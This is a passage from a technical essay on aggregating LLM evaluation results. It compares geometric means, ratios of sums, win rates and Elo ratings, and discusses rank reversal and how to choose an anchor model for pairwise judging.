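(Πⱼ [s(i, j) / s(r, j)])^(1/m) = G(i) / G(r),

where G is the geometric mean of a system's own scores. Changing the reference changes only G(r), which is the same for every system, and so can't affect their order. The ratio between two systems' results is G(i)/G(k) whatever the reference. In the example, B leads with every reference: it gets 1.09 relative to A and 1.20 relative to C, and neither rival reaches 1 relative to B.

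The order by geometric mean is the same whichever system is the reference, but it depends on where the scale starts, so the scores need a true zero, as on a ratio scale. Suppose an evaluator adds ten points to every score, so that the scale runs from 11 to 20. The gaps between the sums don't change, but the geometric means become 16.09 for A, 16.00 for B and 15.27 for C, and A overtakes B.

Very low scores also have a large effect, as A's 2 on prompt 5 showed. Lowering a score from 2 to 1 halves the product, just as lowering one from 10 to 5 does. Some evaluators want this effect. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that make long videos, combines three aspects of quality with a geometric mean so that strength in one can't fully make up for weakness in another. Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 have the same arithmetic mean as scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.05, but the geometric means are 0.600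 and 0.335.

A single zero makes the whole product zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how efficiently organisations use AI models, avoids this by replacing zeros with 10⁻⁹ and describes the effect on other scores as negligible. That is true, but the result for the organisation with the zero depends on the replacement value. With three metrics, scores of 1, 1 and 0 would give 0.001 under this rule and 0.1 if the replacement were 10⁻³. An organisation scoring 0.05 on all three metrics would therefore rank above it with 10⁻⁹ and below it with 10⁻³.

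The geometric mean is easiest to justify for quantities like time and money, which have a true zero. *PRISM* (2025), a system for finding information in financial documents, uses a weighted geometric mean of ratios for response time, cost and quality, partly because the ranking then doesn't depend on how the criteria are normalised. It is much less clear whether a judge's score has a true zero.

### The dispute over computer benchmarks

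Computer engineers have argued about these calculations for forty years. They time several programs on each machine and want one number for its speed, often relative to a reference machine. In *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), Philip Fleming and John Wallace recommended the geometric mean for results divided by those of a reference machine. Smith replied in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (1988) with an example of three computers running two programs that involve the same amount of work.

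| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| Program 2 | 1,000 s | 100 s | 20 s |
| Total time | 1,001 s | 110 s | **40 s** |
| Geometric mean of times | 31.6 s | 31.6 s | **20 s** |

Fleming and Wallace were right about the mean of ratios, which can make each of two computers look slower than the other. Computer 2 takes 10 times as long as Computer 1 on one program and 0.1 times as long on the other, for an average ratio of 5.05. With Computer 2 as the reference, Computer 1 also averages 5.05. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, describes the same paradox, with two computers that each come out 5.05 times as fast as the other.

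Smith objected that the geometric mean rates Computers 1 and 2 as equal, although Computer 1 takes nine times as long to finish the work. Smith called it consistent but "consistently wrong", and recommended the ratio of sums, which adds up the times first and then divides by the reference's total. Smith also used an example from Fleming and Wallace's paper, in which two programs are weighted 0.6 and 0.4. One processor was the slowest of three by weighted average time, at 38 units against 28 and 32, but the fastest by weighted geometric mean, at 23.0 against 26.4 and 30.3. Smith acknowledged that Fleming and Wallace had used this example to make the same point about adding raw times.

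Mashey, in *Summarizing Benchmarks Is No Mean Feat*, later defended the geometric mean on statistical grounds. He argues that the "War of Means" has lasted so long because engineers approached it with algebra rather than statistics. In Iqbal and John's (2010) summary of this view, the programs in a benchmark are a sample from a larger population, and if the logarithms of the speed ratios follow a bell curve, the geometric mean is the natural estimate of a typical ratio. SPEC, which produces a widely used set of processor benchmarks, kept using the geometric mean despite the criticism.

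Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, aims to settle "once and for all" which mean to use by asking what the evaluator wants to improve. If equal percentage changes matter equally on every program, the geometric mean is right. If equal absolute changes matter equally, the arithmetic mean is right for quantities proportional to the goal, and the harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal) is right for quantities inversely proportional to it. Nematallah sides with SPEC because a test program's length is unrelated to its importance. On one machine, a program took 503 seconds and another took 113, but that doesn't make the longer one 4.5 times as important. An engineer who will run all the programs one after another should still add the times.

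This is the most useful answer for evaluators of language models too, but judge scores don't fit either case well. Smith could add times because a second is the same in any program, whereas a judge's points aren't guaranteed to be equal in that way. The geometric mean treats going from 1 to 2 as worth as much as going from 5 to 10. This seems the harder assumption to defend, because on most judges' scales the first change would replace a terrible reply with a nearly terrible one, and the second would replace a mediocre reply with an excellent one. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recomputed language-model leaderboards with geometric and harmonic means. That is easier to justify when the inputs are task scores such as accuracy, where zero means that the model got nothing right.

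### Rank reversal in the analytic hierarchy process

An evaluator can also divide each system's score by the combined score of all the systems, which makes the whole field the reference. Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, a method for choosing among options, does something similar. Its users compare the options on each criterion, convert the comparisons into shares that add up to 1, and take a weighted average of the shares across criteria. Belton and Gear (1983) showed in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* that adding a copy of an existing option can reverse the order of the others.

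The scores of A, B and C are enough to produce a reversal of this kind if we treat each prompt as a criterion, weight the five prompts equally, and divide every score by the total for its prompt.

| Average share | A | B | C | Copy of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three systems | **0.348** | 0.340 | 0.312 | – |
| With a copy of A | 0.248 | **0.258** | 0.245 | 0.248 |

Adding the copy puts B ahead of A. It raises the total on prompt 1 from 19 to 29 but on prompt 5 only from 15 to 17, so each point counts for less mainly on the prompts where A does well. A developer who enters two nearly identical versions of a model could therefore lower that model's rank.

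Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella call rank reversal the method's best-known drawback and note that it contradicts the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that the order of two options not depend on which others are present. Aires and Ferreira (2018) report in *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* that Belton and Gear proposed a new normalisation and that Saaty and Luis Vargas replied in 1984. Belton and Gear proposed dividing by the best option's value rather than by the total. Adding a copy of an existing option then leaves the order unchanged, but adding an option that exceeds the current best value can still change it. In the example, dividing by the best score on each prompt ranks the systems B, A, C. If a fourth system scores 10 on prompt 5 and badly elsewhere, the order of the original three becomes A, B, C.

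*Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) proposes a better repair, which is to change the weights whenever the normalisation changes. If we weight each prompt in proportion to its total, the divisions cancel and we are comparing sums again. Holder (1990), in *Some Comments on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, suggested a multiplicative scale for the judgments. Multiplying the shares instead of averaging them would also prevent reversals, because each prompt's total would cancel just as G(r) does. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* argues that reversals don't invalidate the method but do limit the situations it suits. When resources are scarce, for example, a new option might change what the others are worth. But we see little reason why adding a chatbot to a leaderboard would change how good the others' replies are.

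### Vicuna and QLoRA as a percentage of ChatGPT

Two influential evaluations from 2023 used ratios of sums. The Vicuna team published its figure of 92% in March. Two months later, *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to fine-tune large models with far less memory. It reported that the largest of the Guanaco chatbots, a family trained with this method, reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance.

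Dettmers and colleagues used the Vicuna team's prompts and method, and compared every model with ChatGPT. Because GPT-4 tended to give the first answer a higher score, they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the two percentages. Guanaco 65B scored 96.7% in one order and 101.9% in the other.

In this design, ChatGPT gets new scores in every pairing, so each system has its own denominator and the percentages may not rank systems by their sums. If ChatGPT's total varied with the opponent as much as Vicuna's did in the LMSYS test, from 638 to 704, two systems with 600 points each could get 94% and 85%.

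Dettmers and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare every pair of systems, choosing the better answer or declaring a tie, and turned the results into Elo ratings.

| System | Percentage of ChatGPT's score | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 114.5% | 1348 |
| ChatGPT | 100% | 966 |
| Guanaco 65B | 99.3% | 1022 |
| Guanaco 33B | 97.8% | 992 |
| Vicuna 13B | 94.9% | 974 |
| Bard | 94.8% | 902 |
| Guanaco 13B | 90.4% | 916 |
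| Guanaco 7B | 87.0% | 879 |

ChatGPT is second by percentage and fifth by Elo. Guanaco 13B and Google's chatbot Bard also swap places. The same judge evaluated the same prompts for both columns, but it gave scores for the percentages and made choices for the Elo ratings. The percentages are also uncertain, with margins of 4.1 points for Bard and 5.2 for Guanaco 13B. The Elo margins are only one point, but they come from repeating the calculation 10,000 times and don't cover the uncertainty from having just 80 prompts.

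The head-to-head results help explain both changes. GPT-4 preferred Guanaco 65B to ChatGPT by 16 percentage points (wins minus losses, as a share of comparisons), and preferred Guanaco 33B and Vicuna to ChatGPT by 10 points each. So ChatGPT was already behind before any Elo calculation. It may have lost often by small margins and won by larger ones, like A in the example, or GPT-4 may have judged differently when it had to choose. We can't tell from the published totals which explanation is right.

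GPT-4 preferred Bard to Guanaco 13B by 12 points in a direct comparison, which agrees with the percentages. Bard's Elo rating is lower, however, because it lost more heavily to other systems. For example, it lost to Vicuna by 50 points, while Guanaco 13B lost by 20. In this case, by contrast, the reversal seems to come from the aggregation rule, because the direct result and the rating are based on the same set of choices.

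Changing the judge or the prompts changed ChatGPT's rank about as much as switching from percentages to Elo did. Human raters ranked it seventh of the eight systems on the same 80 prompts, and GPT-4 ranked it second on 953 prompts from another collection, Open Assistant.

### Whether a judge's score has a zero

"90% as good" would have a clear meaning if a score of zero meant no quality at all. Dettmers and colleagues gave human raters a 1-to-10 form with the wording of the original Vicuna evaluation, so a chatbot with the lowest score on all 80 questions would still get 80 points, or 12% of ChatGPT's 693. Renumbering the scale from 0 to 9 would fix that and lower Vicuna's percentage from 92% to 91%. But a useless reply might deserve more than the minimum, since a dangerous reply is worse. If a useless reply scores 5 on the original scale, only the points above 5 count, and Vicuna's percentage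 falls to 81%.

When every system is compared with the same reference total, the ratio of sums ranks them the same way wherever the scoring scale's zero is. The size of the ratio isn't meaningful, though, because it changes with the zero. Alpaca scored 583 points to Vicuna's 704, or 83%, although GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer on more than 90% of the questions. A reader who saw only the percentage could easily think the two were close.

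Dettmers and colleagues saw part of this problem. They thought their percentages were so uncertain because it is "unclear what 8 on a 10 point scale means" in different situations, and they recommended Elo ratings instead. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) argues for keeping absolute ratings, because an absolute score shows how far a model is from a "perfect" one, while an Elo rating doesn't show how good its answers are. That argument is reasonable, but it fixes only the top of the scale, so the natural ratio is between the models' shortfalls from the maximum. Vicuna fell 162 points short of the possible 800 and ChatGPT fell 107 short, so Vicuna was 51% further from perfect, even though the same scores made it 92% as good as ChatGPT.

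A percentage is easier to defend when the scores are first calibrated into probabilities of acceptance, because a score of zero then means that nobody would accept the reply, and a ratio of 90% means that a method produces nine-tenths as many acceptable replies as the reference.

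## Win rates and the size of a win

A win rate uses only which of two answers is better, so the judge's scale doesn't need a true zero or equal steps. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) defines it as the probability that one policy beats another on a random prompt, with a tie counting as half a win. The difference in mean score measures how many more points one policy scores than the other, on average across prompts.

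### When win rates and means agree

Write D for one policy's score minus the other's on a random prompt. Then

win rate = P(D > 0) + ½ × P(D = 0)

difference in means = E[D],

where E stands for the average. In the five-prompt example, C's score minus A's is −7, −7, 2, 2 and 5. C has a win rate of 60% against A, but its mean is 5.4 and A's is 6.4. Splitting the average into wins and losses shows how this can happen:

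E[D] = P(win) × average winning margin − P(loss) × average losing margin.

For C, this comes to 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 7 = −1. C wins 1.5 times as often as it loses, but its average loss is 2.3 times as large as its average win. The policy that wins more often has the lower mean whenever the ratio of its average loss to its average win exceeds its ratio of wins to losses.

If a judge gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10, each win is by at least one point and each loss by at most nine, so a policy that wins more than nine times as often as it loses must have the higher mean score. On a scale from 1 to 5, winning more than four times as often is enough. When two methods are closely matched, a higher win rate doesn't guarantee a higher mean.

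The two measures also agree on which policy leads if the score difference D is symmetric about some centre c, meaning that values of c + t and c − t are equally likely for every t. The difference in means is then c. If c is positive, the chance of a loss, P(D < 0), equals P(D > 2c) by symmetry. The chance of a win minus the chance of a loss is therefore P(0 < D ≤ 2c), which can't be negative. So the policy with the higher mean wins at least as often as it loses.

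Even when score differences are symmetric, though, win rates and average leads can rank several methods differently against the same opponent. Suppose the differences follow bell curves. One method leads the opponent by 1 point on average with a standard deviation of 1, and another leads by 2 points with a standard deviation of 4. The first has a win rate of 84% and the second only 69%, despite its larger average lead.

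### A policy that usually wins and does worse

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) proves that choosing by win rate can lead to a policy with a lower expected reward. For example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The risky action's expected reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, but it beats the safe one 90% of the time, for a net win rate (wins minus losses) of 0.8. Training on comparisons alone therefore moves towards the risky action, whereas maximising expected reward picks the safe one. Any loss greater than 9 makes the risky action worse on average, but the size of the loss doesn't affect the win rate.

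In Yu's example, the payoff of an action is random. In an evaluation, random sampling of prompts can have the same effect. A policy that is one point better on nine prompts in ten and 20 points worse on the tenth has the same win rate and average loss as in Yu's example.

Giving the training method numerical rewards doesn't always solve the problem. In Yu's test runs, a version of GRPO that divides rewards by their spread within each group chose the risky action 20 times out of 20. Only the version without that division chose the safe action.

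### The argument that only win rates count

Zhang and Ranganath's proof that only forms of the win rate are acceptable depends on two requirements and assumes that the evaluator has only preferences between pairs of answers.

One requirement is consistency with preferences. In the simplest case, there is one prompt, one answer from the policy and one from its opponent. If judges prefer the policy's answer with probability p, the policy's value must be h(p) for some strictly increasing function h. This requirement seems modest, because without it an evaluation could give a high value to a policy whose only answer judges reject.

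But h is the same for every prompt, so any two answers that judges prefer with equal probability must be equally valuable. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe a case where this seems wrong. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and accurate health information over dangerous advice. Both preferences are close to 100%, although the second matters far more.

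Zhang and Ranganath also require consistency with how often each answer occurs. If a policy behaves like one policy 70% of the time and like another 30% of the time, its value must be 70% of the first policy's value plus 30% of the second's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opposing answers. Every evaluation is a mixture of the simplest cases, so the value has to be an average over prompts, answers and opposing answers:

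value = E[h(P(judge prefers the policy's answer))].

This is a good reason to distrust a test on stored pairs of answers that the policy would almost never write. It also excludes some sensible evaluations that aren't averages. For example, a hospital might reject any policy that gives more than one dangerous answer in 10,000.

Zhang and Ranganath leave the choice of prompts open, so an evaluator can give medical questions more weight by including more of them. But this also gives more weight to medical questions on which the answers differ only in style. The evaluator would still need a source other than the preferences to determine how many to include.

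An evaluator who accepts both requirements still has to choose h, and that choice can change which policy wins. Suppose judges prefer policy P to the opponent with probability 60% on every prompt. They prefer policy Q to the same opponent with probability 99% on a quarter of the prompts and 45% on the rest. If h(p) = p, the averages are the ordinary win rates, 60% for P and 58.5% for Q. If h(p) = log[p / (1 − p)], the log-odds, the averages are 0.41 for P and 1.00 for Q.

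The log-odds version is especially important because of its link to mean reward. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference between the answers' rewards, so averaging them gives the difference in mean reward. A mean then counts as a form of win rate under the proof. Zhang and Ranganath point this out but add that real judges need not follow the model.

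They also prove that, under Bradley–Terry, the policy that gives the highest-reward answer to each prompt is best for every choice of h and every opponent. The choice of h still matters when a policy can improve on some prompts only by getting worse on others, which seems to be common in practice. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during DPO training, and 27% of them had a worse loss than at the start even though the overall loss improved.

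### Whether preferences are all there is

Whitfill and Slocum also begin with preferences between pairs of answers, but they prove that no training method using only such data can always find the best policy. For example, suppose two policies differ on two prompts, and each is better on one. Two developers agree about which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their preference data are identical, so any method must choose the same policy for both, and that policy will be wrong for one of them.

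This is compatible with Zhang and Ranganath's result, because a win rate may be the only evaluation that preference data can support and still not be enough to identify the better policy.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much can be lost when users have different tastes. In their model, each user values every answer between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β[u(x) − u(y)])). A larger β means that users choose the answer they value more with greater reliability. Distortion is the highest achievable average value divided by the average value a method achieves, in the worst case. If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

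(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

With β = 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time. The bound is still about 2.5, so every method has some population for which it achieves no more than about 40% of the possible value. This is a worst case, so the typical loss could be much smaller.

Evaluators can often ask how much better one answer is, as well as which one is better. Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. The labelers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than stating a preference. Replacing an error message with a full answer about data structures received a value of 6.34, while replacing an accurate answer about nuclear families with a more formal one received 0.13.

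Whitfill and Slocum tested whether these amounts help by using pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts, so that people could say which whole policy they preferred. A version of DPO trained on the amounts favored the preferred policy in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The two methods agreed in 353 cases, so using the amounts usually didn't change the choice. In the other 48, the version with amounts was right 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%. The payments were hypothetical, but this is good evidence that people can report how much an improvement matters.

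### Rare and severe failures

The case for counting the size of a win is strongest when a policy is usually slightly better but occasionally does serious harm. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one policy wins a prompt by 100 because it corrects a critical medical error, while its rival wins two other prompts by 0.2 each. The rival has the higher win rate, two out of three, but very few people would choose it.

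Medical evaluations don't always distinguish narrow wins from large ones. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) lets experts call an answer "somewhat better" or "much better", but counts either rating as one win on the quality being rated. Sood, who generally favors win rates, accepts that they are not enough for safety thresholds or for weighing costs against benefits.

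Switching to mean scores may not help much, though. On a scale from 1 to 10, even a fatal mistake can lower a score by only nine points, so the scale couldn't represent the loss of 20 in Yu's example. Rare failures may also be missing from the test. If a policy fails badly on one prompt in 1,000, a test of 500 random prompts has a 61% chance of containing no such failure. An evaluator who fears a particular failure would do better to write prompts that might provoke it, and to report the number of failures separately.

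Judges' scores may also be too poor to justify using their magnitudes. Yu had two Gemini models assess written descriptions of simulated moon landings. When the models scored each landing from 0 to 10, the weaker model's scores identified the better of two landings 57% of the time and the stronger model's 55%, counting ties as half right. When they compared two landings directly, the weaker model was right 65% of the time and the stronger model 66%. The stronger model's scores were less accurate because it gave so many 0s and 9s that half of the pairs tied. The result shows that a judge can get better at comparing without getting better at scoring, though moon landings are very different from ordinary chatbot replies.

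### Between a win and a score

Several rules keep some information about the size of a win. We can try them on A and C, counting a gap of at least four points as a large win.

| What a win is worth | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | **3** |
| 1 point, or 2 if large | 4 | 4 |
| 1 point, or 3 if large | **6** | 5 |
| The winner's score | 20 | **21** |
| The winner's margin | **14** | 9 |

Weighting each win by its full margin gives A a five-point lead, the same as its lead by sum. This method is therefore equivalent to comparing mean scores and relies on the same assumptions about the scale.

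**Graded preferences** are a coarser version of this. Arena-Hard counts a strong preference three times, which would put A ahead here, but with any weight below two, C would stay ahead.

Grades can still be useful if judges apply them well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) notes that the usual accuracy measure for reward models checks only whether the model picks the right answer, and adds measures of how well it predicts the strength of a preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) estimates strength from how long people take to choose, rather than asking them for it. It recovered the sizes of differences in value better than a standard Bradley–Terry model.

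**Soft wins** use the judge's probability of preferring an answer instead of a win or a loss. Suppose a judge prefers one policy with probability 55% on three prompts and 5% on two. Counting each prompt as a win for the more likely winner gives that policy a win rate of 60%, but averaging the probabilities gives 35%. Soft wins stop narrow preferences from counting as much as clear ones. However, they measure the judge's confidence, so an improvement in spelling counts as much as an improvement in safety if the judge is equally sure of both.

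**Calibrated wins** correct the judge's probabilities using a small sample of trusted verdicts. Sood's method has three steps:

1. A cheap judge assesses both policies' answers to every prompt, which gives a signed gap z for each prompt. The gap can come from a direct comparison or from subtracting one score from the other.
2. A trusted judge, such as a human expert, compares the answers to a small share of the prompts. The evaluator uses these verdicts to fit a curve m(z), the chance that the trusted judge prefers the first answer when the gap is z. One option is m(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−bz)), where the data determine b.
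3. The evaluator averages m(z) over all the prompts.

The average equals the trusted judge's win rate if the curve is correct for the prompts in the evaluation. Sood tried the approach on public data, with GPT-4.1 nano as the cheap judge and GPT-5, rather than a person, as the trusted one. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and the fitted b was 4.26, so a lead of 0.05, such as 0.86 against 0.81, meant only a 55% chance of winning.

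Sood concludes from these data that the cheap judge is better at comparing answers than at measuring their quality. It gave 61% of the answers a score of exactly 0.85, and its scores correlated with the trusted judge's at only 0.39. But when it scored two answers differently, it agreed with the trusted judge on which was better 73.6% of the time.

The evidence is weaker for comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which win rates depend on. The judge scored both answers equally in 23 of 49 pairs and was right in 22 of the other 26. But 18 of those 22 pairs involved a deliberately unhelpful policy. The judge was right in four of the remaining eight untied pairs, no better than a coin toss. Calibration can turn such weak signals into accurate probabilities near 50%, but it can't help the judge detect differences it misses.

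An evaluator who already has scores can also report both the win rate and the average gap, which would make it easy to spot a policy with a high win rate but a negative average gap. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) calculates both from the same judge calls, with the gap on a five-point scale.

### What win rates encourage developers to build

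The aggregation rule may also influence which models developers build. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) shows that competing for wins can lead developers to build similar models, even when users would benefit from specialized ones.

In their setup, a user with several models tends to pick the best one for each task but sometimes makes mistakes. The chance of picking a model rises with e^(v/β), where v is the quality of its answer and β is the amount of noise in the choice. A developer has a fixed total of quality to divide among tasks.

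Suppose there are two tasks, an existing model has quality 5 on both, and β = 1. A new developer has 12 points to allocate.

| Division of the 12 points | Average win rate | Total quality users receive |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | **73%** | 11.5 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | **17.0** |

A developer who wants wins will divide its points equally across tasks, although users would gain more from a specialist. Once a model wins a task nearly every time, improving it further there adds almost no wins, so the developer gains more by working on a closer contest. Donahue and Raghavan prove that a developer with enough points will always equalise its win rate across tasks. A weaker developer may specialise, because with only 8 points it wins 48% of the time by putting them all on one task and 27% by dividing them equally.

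The incentive also affects small improvements to existing models. With two competitors, one model's gain in win rate is the other's loss, so both developers gain most from improving on the same task, the one where their models are most closely matched. Users would benefit most if the developers worked on different tasks.

Donahue and Raghavan propose a weighted win rate, which multiplies a model's chance of being picked by the quality of its answer. In the table above, this gives 8.8 for the equal division and 12.0 for the specialist. They also simulated a new model entering a market of three weak ones, using scores on 13 tasks from the benchmark MT-Bench-101. The new model's win rate was highest when it spread its quality across all 13 tasks. Reaching the top score on 12 tasks and abandoning the other maximised its weighted win rate, and users gained more overall than under the first strategy.

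Weighted wins can leave users worse off than ordinary wins do. Donahue and Raghavan give an example in which a model that is weaker on both tasks improves just enough to attract users away from a better one. Weighted wins also require users to rate quality, which people are bad at, and that is partly why evaluators adopted win rates. Specialists also help only users who can choose among many models.

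Developers competing on win rate can still end up with different models. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) lets developers differ in how easily they can improve each skill. In one example, two developers care only about win rate and cost, but each is four times as productive as the other at a different skill, and both specialise. Developers with the same strengths can end up with identical models.

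Raman and colleagues then examined Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 and found a mix of the two patterns. Developers improved most where they were behind, and a gap 10 points larger predicted 4.8 points more improvement. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53%. But developers did not converge on one profile of strengths, and some differences lasted throughout, such as Cohere's relative strength in creative writing. Raman and colleagues caution that they can't tell from these data whether the way models are evaluated caused the changes.

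## The opponent and the treatment of ties

A win rate describes a pair of systems. In the five-prompt example, C wins 60% of its comparisons with A and 60% with B, but it could win every comparison or none against some other system. A leaderboard gives each system one number, so its designers must choose the opponents. They must also decide how much a tie is worth.

### One anchor or the whole field

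Write w(i, k) for the win rate of system i against system k, and M for the number of systems.

| Design | Number reported for system i | Pairs of answers to judge per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchor a | w(i, a) | M − 1 |
| Average over the field | average of w(i, k) over all rivals k | M(M − 1)/2 |
| Round robin with a fitted rating | a Bradley–Terry strength fitted to every w(i, k) | M(M − 1)/2 |

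A round robin compares every pair of systems equally often, so the last two designs rank the systems in the same order. The main choice is whether to compare each system with one opponent or with all the others.

The choice of anchor can change which method wins, even when the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose we compare A, B and C with each of three anchors, whose answers always score 4, 6 and 8 respectively, and count a tie as half a win.

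| Anchor's score on every prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | **100%** | 60% |
| 6 | 40% | 50% | **60%** |
| 8 | **40%** | 0% | 0% |

An anchor like this works as a pass mark. Wins against the weak anchor measure how often a method avoids a bad reply, and wins against the strong one measure how often it writes an excellent reply. Only the middle anchor gives the order C, B, A, the same as counting wins against all rivals.

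Besides its low cost, a fixed anchor has the advantage that adding a fourth method can't change the order of the first three, because each method's result depends only on its own answers and the anchor's.

### Cycles in a judge's preferences

Real judges are less consistent than the one in the example. A judge may prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Xu and colleagues looked for such cycles on AlpacaEval's prompts. They had GPT-4 Turbo compare every pair among 20 models, showing it each pair of answers in both orders and counting its probability of preferring an answer as a fraction of a win. They also tested a weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on selected groups of three models.

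GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in strength, and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5 Turbo's were inconsistent on 21% to 23% of prompts in every group. Much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's inconsistency came from position bias. On more than 96% of prompts, swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of its three preferences. But GPT-4 Turbo also produced some cycles on prompts where the order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo applies different criteria to different pairs when the answers are similar in quality. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but produced more cycles, and letting the judge declare ties increased both.

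Averaging over prompts hid most of this inconsistency. No three models formed a cycle in their overall win rates, but there were milder inconsistencies. For example, GPT-4 Turbo, which was also one of the contestants, won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, so the two should do equally well against any other model. Against Claude 3 Opus, however, GPT-4 Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%, so using Opus as the anchor would put them four points apart.

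Xu and colleagues then used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models held the same position in all of them. On average, 61% of models kept their position between any two rankings. Both figures count a move of one place the same as a move of ten, so they can exaggerate the instability. Xu and colleagues attribute it to the judge's non-transitive preferences, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the anchors scoring 4, 6 and 8 reordered A, B and C even though every verdict was consistent. A better judge would probably reduce the instability but not eliminate it.

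The round robin matched Chatbot Arena's human ranking somewhat better than AlpacaEval's fixed anchor did. Xu and colleagues measured agreement using Kendall's correlation, which depends on how many pairs of models two rankings put in opposite orders. It rose from 63.2% with the fixed anchor to 68.4% with the round robin, meaning that the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from 35 to 30 out of 190. Correcting for the judge's preference for long answers had a much larger effect, cutting the number to 17 with the fixed anchor and 13 with the round robin.

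A round robin stops the ranking from depending on one opponent, but it only averages over cycles in the judge's preferences, and its results still depend on which systems are included. Adding a model also means comparing it with every other model. To reduce the number of comparisons, Xu and colleagues propose a tournament that places a new model by something like a binary search, matching it each time against a model near its current estimated strength. On a leaderboard of 20, a new model needs five opponents, and the resulting rankings agreed with human voters almost exactly as well as those from the full round robin.

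### Why a middling anchor works best

Many evaluators will keep using an anchor because it requires fewer comparisons, so it matters which one they choose. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. Five AI judges compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, making 866,250 comparisons. The researchers then ranked the models using only the comparisons with one anchor, and repeated this for all 22 possible anchors. The table gives Kendall's correlation between each anchor's ranking and the rankings from the full round robin and Chatbot Arena, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

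| Anchor | Round robin | Human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3 30B A3B | 0.948 | 0.495 |
| o1 | 0.948 | 0.476 |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 0.939 | 0.467 |
| Athene V2 Chat | 0.922 | 0.429 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.922 | 0.486 |
| o3 Mini High | 0.913 | 0.476 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 0.913 | 0.495 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.913 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.913 | 0.457 |
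| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.905 | 0.543 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.905 | 0.505 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| o4 Mini | 0.896 | 0.448 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.879 | 0.486 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 0.870 | 0.476 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.870 | 0.381 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.861 | 0.476 |
| Qwen3 235B A22B | 0.844 | 0.571 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |

The best anchor, the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B, ordered only 5 of the 231 pairs differently from the round robin. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the field, with 21 pairs. Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked near the bottom, was almost as bad. The human column is less certain, because the same paper elsewhere gives a range of 0.37 to 0.56 for this judge. In both versions of the human figures, the gap between the best and worst anchors is at least 0.19. That is at least as large as the 0.18 gap between the best and worst of the five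 judges when each judged a full round robin.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues explain the pattern by counting informative prompts. A prompt helps to separate two models only if they get different verdicts against the anchor. If the judge reports only wins and losses, and a share p of the models beat the anchor on a prompt, the chance that the prompt separates two randomly chosen models is about

2p(1 − p).

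The chance that two models get different results against the anchor is 50% when half the models beat it and 18% when only a tenth do. The strongest model, o3, beat every rival on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so with o3 as the anchor those prompts provide almost no information about how the others rank. Distinguishing slight from clear wins recovers some information. With those labels, 45% of comparisons were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest figure.

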